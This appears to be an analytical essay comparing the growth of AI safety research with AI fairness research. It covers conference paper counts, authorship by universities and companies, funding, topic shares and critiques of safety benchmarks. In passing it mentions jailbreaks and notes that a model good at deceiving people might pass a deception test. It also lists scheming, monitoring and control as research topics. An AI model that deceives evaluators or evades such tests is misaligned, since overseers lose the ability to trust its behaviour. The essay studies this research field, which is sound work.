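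The choice of conferences also affects the result. The study includes three conferences dedicated to ethics and none dedicated to safety, because it leaves out SaTML and IASEAI. Adding them would lower the share of safety papers at general conferences from 97.1%, but probably not by much. Even with 200 more safety papers at dedicated conferences, the share would still be 89%.

Ethics research is unusually concentrated, with a third of it appearing at conferences that publish 2.5% of the papers. But the other two thirds appear at general conferences, so fairness researchers did not withdraw to FAccT, their flagship conference. The ethics conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025.

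### Labels that cover both fields

The main conferences' subject areas are little help in telling the two fields apart. In 2025, ICLR put alignment, fairness, safety and privacy in a single area. ICML grouped fairness, privacy, robustness and safety under "trustworthy machine learning", while NeurIPS had an area for social and economic aspects of machine learning that included both fairness and safety.

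As with the Emerging Technology Observatory's totals, growth in such an area could come from either fairness or safety. If the area went from 80 fairness papers and 20 safety papers to 80 of each, it would grow by 60%, although the number of safety papers had quadrupled and the number of fairness papers had not changed.

"Trustworthy" can also cover work that belongs to neither field. Trustworthy Agentic AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026), from a workshop at AAAI, lists a framework for governing AI agents while they run, a method for extracting information from documents, and another for training several agents to use tools. The last two may make a system more dependable, but much ordinary engineering also does that.

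Classifying each paper separately helps, but the result still depends on the definitions. Silva and Oduro found that their labels agreed with Roytburg and Miller's on 96.6% of the shared papers at FAccT but only 37.3% at NeurIPS. Definitions matter much more at NeurIPS because most safety research there has to be picked out from papers on other subjects, while papers are at FAccT because of their subject, which leaves little to dispute.

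### Whether safety needs a flagship conference

Safety researchers may have no equivalent of FAccT because they haven't needed one. A student with a good paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) can publish it at NeurIPS, which will help their career more than a small new conference would. The yearly counts support this explanation, since safety papers reached a larger share of papers at the main conferences than fairness papers had, even without a dedicated conference.

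General conferences may accept only the parts of a field that their reviewers know how to judge. Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy, which has well-developed mathematics. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES were spread across governance, participation and accountability, topics that machine-learning conferences rarely cover. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers focused on race, while the four machine-learning conferences published 30.

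Safety research could have a similar gap. Only 1.3% of safety papers in the study were about technical governance and policy, while 4.3% of ethics papers were about governance and law. This is what one would expect of a field that publishes almost entirely at technical conferences, but it doesn't prove that reviewers rejected such work. Researchers may prefer to write policy reports, which the study did not count.

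A dedicated conference does not guarantee a broad field either. Laufer and colleagues say FAccT played a leading role in shaping the fairness research agenda and exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines. But they found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness made up an outsized share of its papers, at the expense of policy and governance. Members they surveyed complained about peer review, a lack of inclusivity and close ties to industry.

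The survey also suggests that having its own conference can narrow a field's membership. Of the 54 people who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the proportions are rough. The result fits the argument from the 2022 exchange that university politics gave fairness research a head start, but it could also mean that people with other views stayed away.

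AAAI's alignment track is a compromise between joining a general conference and founding a new one. Its organisers want alignment to rank alongside research on making AI more capable. Under the call from AAAI (2025), authors had to choose between the alignment track and the main track, with no transfers. Reviewers were to consider whether a paper addressed a central problem in making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and whether it engaged with earlier alignment research. For 2027, AAAI has added a criterion that rewards datasets, benchmarks and other tools and calls for appropriate design in studies with human participants.

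Safety research has a venue with its own standards, but the venue is too small to set standards for the field. The alignment track had 106 papers in 2026, compared with 999 safety papers at ICLR and ICML. General machine-learning reviewers still set the standards for most safety researchers. This has not slowed the field's growth, but it probably affects which kinds of safety research grow.

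## University groups and who writes the papers

Fairness research grew at universities, so the rise in safety papers matches that precedent only if academics are writing them. Most safety papers at the main conferences now come from people with no visible tie to an organisation that specialises in AI safety. Most of these people probably work at universities, though there is no available count to confirm this. A few companies also produce much of the work that other researchers cite.

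### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The conference census searched the full text of the safety papers, including first-page affiliations and acknowledgements, for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match, since a name can belong to an author's employer, a funder, or an organisation that the paper only mentions.

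In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to a listed organisation or funder, but nine papers are too few to say much about that year. Over the whole period, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a tie. The proportion was about a third from 2019 to 2025, then fell by half to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954 papers).

The 16% is a lower bound. The search could not find organisations missing from the list or a mentor thanked deep in an appendix, and the team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations. The search also lacked the full text of 45 ICML 2026 papers. Even if all 45 had a tie, and the search missed a tenth of the ties in the other papers, the proportion would be only about 21%.

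Authors with a tie are often academics, and those without one don't necessarily work at a university. Mila, a Montreal research institute that works closely with the city's universities, is on the list and led 46 of the papers. Only MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, led more, with 48. The census credits a paper to MATS even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements, so a doctoral student's project can count as a MATS paper. A professor with a grant from a listed foundation also has a tie, but an engineer at an unlisted company does not.

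At least nine in ten safety papers at the main conferences had no identified author from the three companies best known for safety research. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, or about 10%, and fewer if any paper had authors from more than one of these companies.

### Universities and companies compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model to pick out work on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias. The universities had 795 such papers and the companies 383.

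That puts the universities' share at two thirds. Their share of the whole field is almost certainly higher, because the sample includes most of the companies that publish a lot of safety research but only six of the world's universities.

Universities also lead ETO's counts by organisation, which cover a much broader category of safety research. Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles from 2019 to 2024 are universities or public institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588. The ten companies with the most articles had 1,787 in total, counting joint articles more than once. That is about 3% of the roughly 56,000 articles worldwide, though some articles have no information about where their authors work.

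In the study by Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Across generative AI as a whole, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. After adjustment for topic, a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper. The companies' fame and access to the newest models may explain part of the difference.

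*What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by social science PhD students, shows a similar split among 200 prominent papers from 2015 to 2025. The students chose the papers by hand, aiming for what people in the field regard as its canon, and mapped who had written with whom. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers. But elite universities ranked highest on a measure that gives an institution more weight when its collaborators are well connected.

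The students warn that their count could overstate the universities' position, because fellows in training programmes may give their graduate school as their affiliation. The same problem probably inflates the university share in the other counts.

Paper counts also leave out research that companies don't publish. Transformer reported in December 2025 that around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, legal and communications staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of failing this review affected which projects people took on. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind.

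Secrecy could make companies' share of papers differ a good deal from their share of research. Suppose companies do half of all safety research but publish only a third of it, while universities publish everything. Companies would then have 25% of the papers. If companies had also done half the research two years earlier but published all of it, their share of papers would have fallen from 50% to 25% with no change in who was doing the research.

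### The new university groups

The most detailed list of university groups comes from a 2025 estimate of how many people work full-time on AI safety. Its staff numbers are essentially informed guesses based on each organisation's website, LinkedIn and publications. The table lists the university groups that the estimate dates to 2022 or later.

| Group or leader | University | Start | Estimated full-time staff |
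|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Northeastern | 2022 | 12 |
| Yaodong Yang | Peking | 2022 | 10 |
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | 2022 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark | MIT | 2022 | 5 |
| AI Safety Student Team | Harvard | 2022 | 5 |
| Alignment Research Group (Sam Bowman) | New York University | 2022, closed 2024 | 5 |
| Shi Feng | George Washington | 2024 | 3 |

The six groups still active have 43 staff between them. Older university groups are larger, including the Stanford Center for AI Safety (2018, 20 staff), Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT (2021, 10 staff) and Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin (2020, 10 staff). About 130 of the 620 technical staff on the list, or one in five, work in groups that can be placed at a university.

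These numbers are rough, and probably too low for universities. The list counts 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center put the true number at about 18. The same person pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Peking is the only Chinese university with a group on the list, although Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are second and third in ETO's count of articles. Some dates are wrong too. The list gives 2016 as the start of David Krueger's group at Cambridge, but he did not become a professor until after 2020.

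Tegmark had been a professor at MIT for many years, so 2022 must be the year his group turned to safety, not the year it began. A field can grow quickly when established professors switch to it, because they already have posts, students and equipment. But a list of new groups will miss professors who moved only half of their students to the subject.

Fairness research developed inside universities more than alignment research did. Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics to studies of deployed systems for face analysis, health care and search, and describe safety as a community that developed "mainly outside of the academy". Several centres with an interest in ethics opened soon after the first fairness workshop in 2014. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence started in 2016, the AI Now Institute started at New York University in 2017, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI started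 in 2019.

Safety had university centres just as early, however. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, and Berkeley's centre dates from 2016. Until recently, though, not many professors outside such centres worked on safety.

Centres are a crude way to compare the fields because they also cover many other subjects. Someone who works at the Leverhulme Centre thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI, and the rest on ethics, the humanities and other subjects. A better comparison would count the professorships advertised in each field each year, but no such count seems to exist.

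### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is the main philanthropic funder of safety research. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. The recipients included non-profits, universities and individual researchers, but the total does not show how much went to universities.

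Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers in the census, about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund appears 10 times and the Future of Life Institute 8 times. Even allowing for acknowledgements that the search missed, most of the papers seem to have had no direct support from Open Philanthropy. This would be expected if professors are mainly using general research grants and students their departments already pay for.

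Public funders have been less enthusiastic about alignment. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have a limited appetite for it, so organisations in the field turn to donors worried about advanced AI. Older kinds of safety research have had public money for years. One reader of Lang's 2023 post pointed to Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, and expected new money to go to similar work, such as analysing the hazards of an aircraft with AI components.

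All academic AI research is poorly funded compared with research at the companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the US federal allocation for non-defence academic AI research at $1.5 billion, and notes that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. This gap has less effect on the number of papers a university can publish than on the kinds of safety research it can do, because studying an existing chatbot costs far less than training a new one.

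### Whether universities are taking the field up

Leon Lang's 2023 post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* gave only one piece of evidence for its prediction, a handful of interested faculty members at Amsterdam, and Lang called that evidence weak. A reader later asked in the comments how the prediction had turned out and whether academia or industry had grown faster.

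David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. He remembers having half a dozen conversations at every AI conference about professors who dismissed the field, just as professors had dismissed deep learning years before.

In Krueger's account, interest surged from 2020 because large language models made alignment commercially useful. Models such as GPT-3 could do many things that only skilled users could get them to do, so methods for making them do what people wanted were obviously valuable. Concern about extinction came later, from 2021 and more so in 2022, when professors who had been in the field at least as long as Krueger began to ask what they should do about it.

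The surge Krueger describes hardly appears in the conference papers of the time, since the census count rises steeply only after 2023. Both could be accurate if researchers took a few years to turn their interest into accepted papers, or if much of the early work went to workshops and forums. Krueger, as one of the few professors known for alignment, may also have met an unusual number of people who were curious about it.

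Many students now want to work on safety. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that it is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, close to the 15.5-fold rise in safety papers between 2022 and 2025. But many applicants must have applied to several programmes, and some will never publish.

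Transformer nevertheless argued in the same article that safety research is moving away from universities. It said that AI companies increasingly do the work themselves, as do non-profits that have more money than universities and can move faster. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. The average stipend for a computer science PhD was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

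Krueger said many researchers also feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced systems, even though some company employees report having little more access to models than academics. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, objected to the delay in publishing. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

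Transformer bases its claim on interviews and does not count who does the research, so it does not contradict the paper counts. Companies and non-profits could be doing a growing share of all safety work while universities write most of the conference papers, particularly if people outside universities see little reason to submit. In a 2023 post that Transformer cites, Krueger listed the reasons these people gave for not publishing in the usual places. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper.

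The conference papers matter more for the comparison with fairness. If alignment follows the same path, academic machine learning will accept it as a subject, and the available evidence suggests that it has. Lang's stronger forecast, that universities would gain on the rest of the safety field, is still undecided because nobody outside the companies can see how much unpublished research the companies do.

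### Why papers have outpaced staff

By the 2025 estimate, the number of safety staff has grown much more slowly than the number of safety papers. About 600 people were working full-time on technical safety research and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. An exponential curve fitted to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years, while safety papers have been doubling about every nine months.

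If the number of staff grew 21% a year, it would have risen 1.8-fold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold. If these staff had written all of the papers, the number of papers per full-time researcher would have had to rise almost ninefold.

Part of the gap arises because the estimate uses each organisation's present number of staff for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look too slow. The estimate for 2015 is about 50 technical staff, but a reader who was in the field then would have guessed 30 at most, and the person who made the estimate agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 would be 35% a year, still far slower than the growth in papers.

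A more important reason is that the estimate counts people at safety organisations and in a few known groups, while most of the growth has been elsewhere. In the census, papers with an identified tie to a listed organisation or funder increased 30-fold, from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026. Papers without one increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The starting numbers are tiny, but 85% of the added papers had no identified tie, and that share would change little if the 2019 split were 7 to 2 instead of 5 to 4.

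Many people who publish on safety do so only occasionally. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 78% of the 20,690 authors had just one paper. A student who spends six months on jailbreaks and then returns to another subject increases the number of safety papers without becoming a full-time safety researcher. Some of the one-paper authors will write more, since many entered the field only recently.

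Growth outside the safety organisations does not fully explain why papers grew faster than staff, because papers with a tie did too. At 21% a year, staff would grow 3.8-fold over seven years, while papers with a tie grew 30-fold. The two figures cover different groups, as a professor with a grant from Open Philanthropy has a tie in the census but may not be on the staff list. The shift from forum posts to conference papers probably accounts for some of the rest.

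The staff estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to how many people have made safety their career at a dedicated organisation. But it measures academic growth poorly, because it leaves out the professors and students who account for most of the change.

### Whether fairness researchers moved into safety

Some new safety authors may have come from fairness research. Fairness researchers already knew how to study the harms of AI systems, and some could have changed subject as money and attention moved to safety. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, but this is almost no evidence for or against such moves.

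Roytburg and Miller sorted authors into safety, ethics and mixed groups using the keywords in their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) were mixed. The main result seems to leave out these mixed authors, judging by the three collaboration percentages that Roytburg and Miller report.

They found that 73.5% of safety authors' links were to other safety authors, which means 2.77 links within safety for every link between safety and ethics (0.735 / 0.265). For ethics authors the figure was 68.2%, or 2.14 links within ethics for every link across. If there are no other links, the proportion that stay on one side is

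(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

This matches the published figure exactly, so the published figure evidently excludes every link to a mixed author. A fairness researcher who starts publishing on safety becomes a mixed author and is no longer counted. The 83.1% therefore measures how rarely people who have stayed in one field write with people who have stayed in the other.

The size of the mixed group doesn't show that many people have moved, either. An author counts as mixed after a single paper that uses keywords from both lists, and about one paper in ten does. Finding out how many have moved would require following named fairness researchers from year to year, as Jurgens did with researchers in natural language processing.

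Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between them. But when they shuffled the authors' field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, which would be true however the authors were divided.

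The content of the papers also suggests that ethics and safety research are separate. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research. They used a language model to score the full text of each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 were attempts to connect the fields and 32 were attacks on the other side.

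Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but that description is too strong for most of these papers. There is no particular reason for a paper on a new way to train a chatbot to discuss ethics research, any more than robotics. If a fairness researcher changed fields and wrote an ordinary safety paper, that paper would be among the 95.4%.

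The yearly counts are better evidence that fairness researchers did not leave in large numbers. Ethics papers roughly kept their share of the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, and fairness kept its place among ethics topics. A large move into safety would have reduced fairness's share of papers unless newcomers had replaced the researchers who left.

Researchers who already worked on language models are a more likely source. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 about why academics in natural language processing had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These academics could start supervising safety projects without learning a new method or finding a new job, and their students could submit the results to conferences where the group already published.

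## What the new safety papers are about

The topics of the safety papers mostly fit the forecast that academics would concentrate on what is easiest to formalise and publish. Interpretability, the largest topic, is a partial exception.

### What fairness researchers concentrated on

Laufer and colleagues sorted the 224 papers in FAccT's proceedings from 2018 to 2021 by topic, allowing more than one topic per paper. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, and accountability and transparency in 26% each. Most of the fairness papers dealt with gaps in outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and offered little on regulation.

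Adult and COMPAS were the most popular datasets, as in the wider fairness literature. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original real-world data.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticised the focus on formal definitions at the field's own conference. They considered most of the papers excellent on their own terms, but argued that almost all covered only a model, its inputs and its outputs, and ignored the people and institutions that use it.

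One example is the risk scores that American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges don't always follow the scores. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation for one group but overrule a quarter of the release recommendations for the other, they release 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. The tool still counts as fair if fairness means recommending release at the same rate for both groups.

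Selbst and colleagues also objected to the habit of building methods meant to work in any setting. A method that makes hiring software fair by one definition can seem ready to use for bail decisions, where fairness may mean something different.

### What the 80% rule leaves out

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has a rough test for hiring. It divides the hiring rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one, and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. Fairness researchers turned this rule into a formal measure of bias.

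Suppose a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so the company fails. It could pass by rejecting seven more men, which would raise the ratio to 0.81 without hiring any more women.

Selbst and colleagues point out that in American law the ratio is only the first step. The employer can reply that its selection test is relevant to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. Two companies can therefore both have a ratio of 0.70 when only one has broken the law, and an algorithm that uses only the ratio can't distinguish them.

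FAccT did broaden. Laufer and colleagues found that work on law, social science and ethics grew more common between 2018 and 2021 and became one of the conference's main themes. To fully match fairness research, safety research would have to start narrow and technical, then broaden somewhat. It is probably too new at the main conferences for us to tell whether it will broaden.

### The topics of the safety papers

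The conference census assigned each of its 2,328 safety papers to one topic. The table leaves out five small topics with 84 papers between them.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what goes on inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep a model reliable when someone tampers with its input | 298 | 12.8% |
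| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find out how it can misbehave | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watch a running model for signs of trouble | 53 | 2.3% |
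| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims or mislead people | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of goals and decisions | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | Deliberately give a model a fault in order to study it | 5 | 0.2% |

The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. Silva and Oduro found a similar mix at ten conferences up to 2025, with 35% of safety papers on interpretability and 18% on alignment training. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% in both studies. The census splits that share almost evenly between the two topics, whereas Silva and Oduro put more than three quarters of it under red-teaming, so the boundary between them depends heavily on the classifier.

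Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the census from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. However, the census found only 105 safety papers in those first three years, so a few prolific research groups could have determined the ranking. Silva and Oduro found a different ranking for 2020, when interpretability and monitoring made up 19 of the 34 papers they classed as safety. Their safety class leaves out attacks on image models, and therefore much of the older work on robustness.

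In the data, interpretability and monitoring grew to roughly 420 papers in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 56% to 33% as research on attacking and constraining language models grew faster. Agent foundations grew only from about 6 papers to about 8 over the same five years, so it lost almost all of its share.

Of the safety papers in the census, 696 (30%) are about alignment itself, which here includes alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming, agent foundations, control and model organisms. If that proportion held in 2026, alignment papers made up about 2.5% of all papers at ICLR and ICML that year, which is close to fairness's share of papers at ten conferences in 2025.

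This estimate depends on whether interpretability papers count as alignment research. Many interpretability researchers hope to detect misaligned goals by looking inside models, and including all interpretability papers would nearly double alignment's share, to 4.8%.

### Whether another team could check the results

Alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards make up 53% of the safety papers. Most work on these four topics counts as easy to formalise under the forecast's test, because another team could check it with an agreed score. For example, a team that invents a new attack can report how often the attack succeeds against a standard list of forbidden requests.

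Scheming and deception are much harder to score, because a model that deceives people well may also pass a test for deception. They are the topic of 1.5% of the papers, which is consistent with the forecast.

Researchers, however, evidently moved into interpretability without waiting for an agreed score. It was already the largest safety topic at the main conferences when *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) left transparency out of a large comparison of safety benchmarks for lack of well-established ones.

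Most interpretability papers use automated metrics, which are scores a computer can calculate. Only about 135 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers did not rely on such metrics, so even if all 135 were about interpretability, more than four in five interpretability papers must have used them. But researchers can invent a score for their own purposes, and another team can recalculate it without finding out whether the explanation of the model is correct.

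More than a quarter of the safety papers are on a topic without an agreed check, which counts against the forecast if it is read strictly. If any repeatable score is enough, 81% of the papers fit it. The strict reading seems closer to the intended meaning, but interpretability is still much easier to publish on than deception, since a student can measure something inside a small model.

A reader of Leon Lang's 2023 post predicted that universities would prefer adversarial robustness and mechanistic interpretability to alignment itself. The census has 955 papers on robustness and interpretability and 621 on alignment training and scalable oversight, so the reader was right on those numbers, though not by a wide margin.

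### Critch's scores for other areas

Andrew Critch's 2020 overview gave neglect scores to fairness and to several areas that overlap with these topics. A high neglect score means an area got much less attention than Critch thought it deserved. The overview also gave helpfulness scores, which are his estimates of how far new work in an area would reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

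| Area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Critch forecast that neglect of interpretability would fall by four points during the 2020s, a drop he predicted for only one other area out of ten. He expected companies to need interpretability because developers who understand their systems can improve them faster. The 657 papers in the census fit the forecast, though his category was wider and included systems designed from the start to be easy to understand.

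Critch thought preference learning (getting a system to learn what people want) was hardly neglected even in 2020. Advertisers had always needed it, and he expected researchers to adapt it quickly to any new way of training AI. That is roughly what happened when developers began training chatbots on human ratings, and alignment training became the census's second-largest topic.

He expected research on agent foundations to grow little at universities, and estimated that about half of the world's progress on the subject came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The census includes 27 papers on agent foundations over eight years.

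These are good forecasts, but they are a weak test because a count of papers can't measure neglect directly and there are only three areas. The topic that grew most was among those he rated most helpful, at 8 out of 10, but preference learning, which also grew, was among the lowest, at 1. By his standards, an area's popularity with academics is a poor guide to its usefulness.

### What counts as evidence, and whose harm

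Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence in each paper's abstract. A paper could use more than one.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

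Safety researchers thus draw the boundary around the model even more tightly than the fairness researchers whom Selbst and colleagues criticised. The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety researchers, because a third of the ethics papers appeared at ethics conferences, where surveys and legal arguments are normal. Overall, 68.5% of ethics papers used automated metrics. If those at technical conferences used them as often as safety papers did, then only 20% of those at ethics conferences used them. The true share is probably higher, because FAccT publishes a lot of machine learning, so the conferences probably explain only part of the gap.

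Only 11.3% of the safety papers mentioned AI harming people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew. It was lowest for interpretability (2%) and much higher for red-teaming (22%). Leaving out interpretability raises the overall safety figure only to about 16%.

The coding rule exaggerates the contrast. Neither a general reference to "harmful content" nor catastrophic risk alone counted as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on stopping terrorists from using AI to start a pandemic might not count. Silva and Oduro also acknowledge that race appears in so few safety papers (8 of 2,182) partly because they classed most research on social bias as ethics. But some of the papers they classed as ethics found that training or filtering models to avoid toxic language harms speakers of African American English. These harms are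 side effects of safety methods, and researchers published the findings as ethics.

Safety papers rarely deal directly with catastrophes either. Silva and Oduro put only 28 of them (1.3%) under control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. In the census, the same four topics account for 4.3%. Most of the papers study how models behave or what happens inside them, without examining the real-world consequences.

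Alignment training has its own version of the 80% rule. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and researchers fit a score r to each answer so that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. Training then pushes the model towards A for everyone, and the disagreement disappears from the data.

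People who study how humans use technology would treat that disagreement as something to investigate. Jessica argued in 2024 that they could contribute most to alignment by taking seriously how much people's values differ, which could mean rethinking a system from the ground up. Collaborating with them is slow and messy, and Jessica saw little incentive for the average machine-learning researcher to try it. Few safety papers include human studies, which is consistent with that lack of incentive.

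### Research published elsewhere

Much safety research never reaches the main conferences, so the census may misrepresent what safety researchers as a whole study. Nine papers on control in eight years are probably a small fraction of what people have written about it.

It weakens the forecast less, because the forecast was about academic research. If people who study deception mostly publish outside the conferences, then academic machine learning has taken up the other topics first, as predicted. The counts don't show whether reviewers reject papers on deception or researchers never submit them. They also don't separate universities from companies, so we can't use them to test whether the academic pressure to publish is the cause.

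The totals could also hide recent growth in the newer topics, but only a limited amount. Even if all 34 papers on scheming and deception had appeared in 2026, they would be only 3.4% of that year's safety papers.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Starting with tractable problems may be good science. Fairness research also began with equations and later brought in law and social science. But progress on these problems is only useful for safety if the scores researchers are improving are related to safety.

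Ren and colleagues tested this with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and reasoning tests, into a single capability score that captured 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. In the table, 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to rank lower on safety.

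| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

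About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its results on them by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

One of their examples of a score that mixes the two is the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score is the sum of an error for misplaced confidence and a term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score even though the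 two are equally well calibrated.

A benchmark can be useful for research even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Someone developing a method of scalable oversight can keep the model fixed and test whether a human or a weaker AI supervises it better with the method than without, so differences between models don't matter. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular, and cite earlier research on image models where this happened. They also argue that if a safety property improves automatically with capability, researchers should work on something else. That is reasonable advice if the property keeps improving in much stronger models, but the correlation cannot establish that it will.

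The newest evidence partly supports them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks on the same subject generally did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another.

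For privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, the relation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. A company could not use such a test to present a larger model as safer. Desai and colleagues also caution that safety may have several parts that don't necessarily improve together, so weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove they are badly made.

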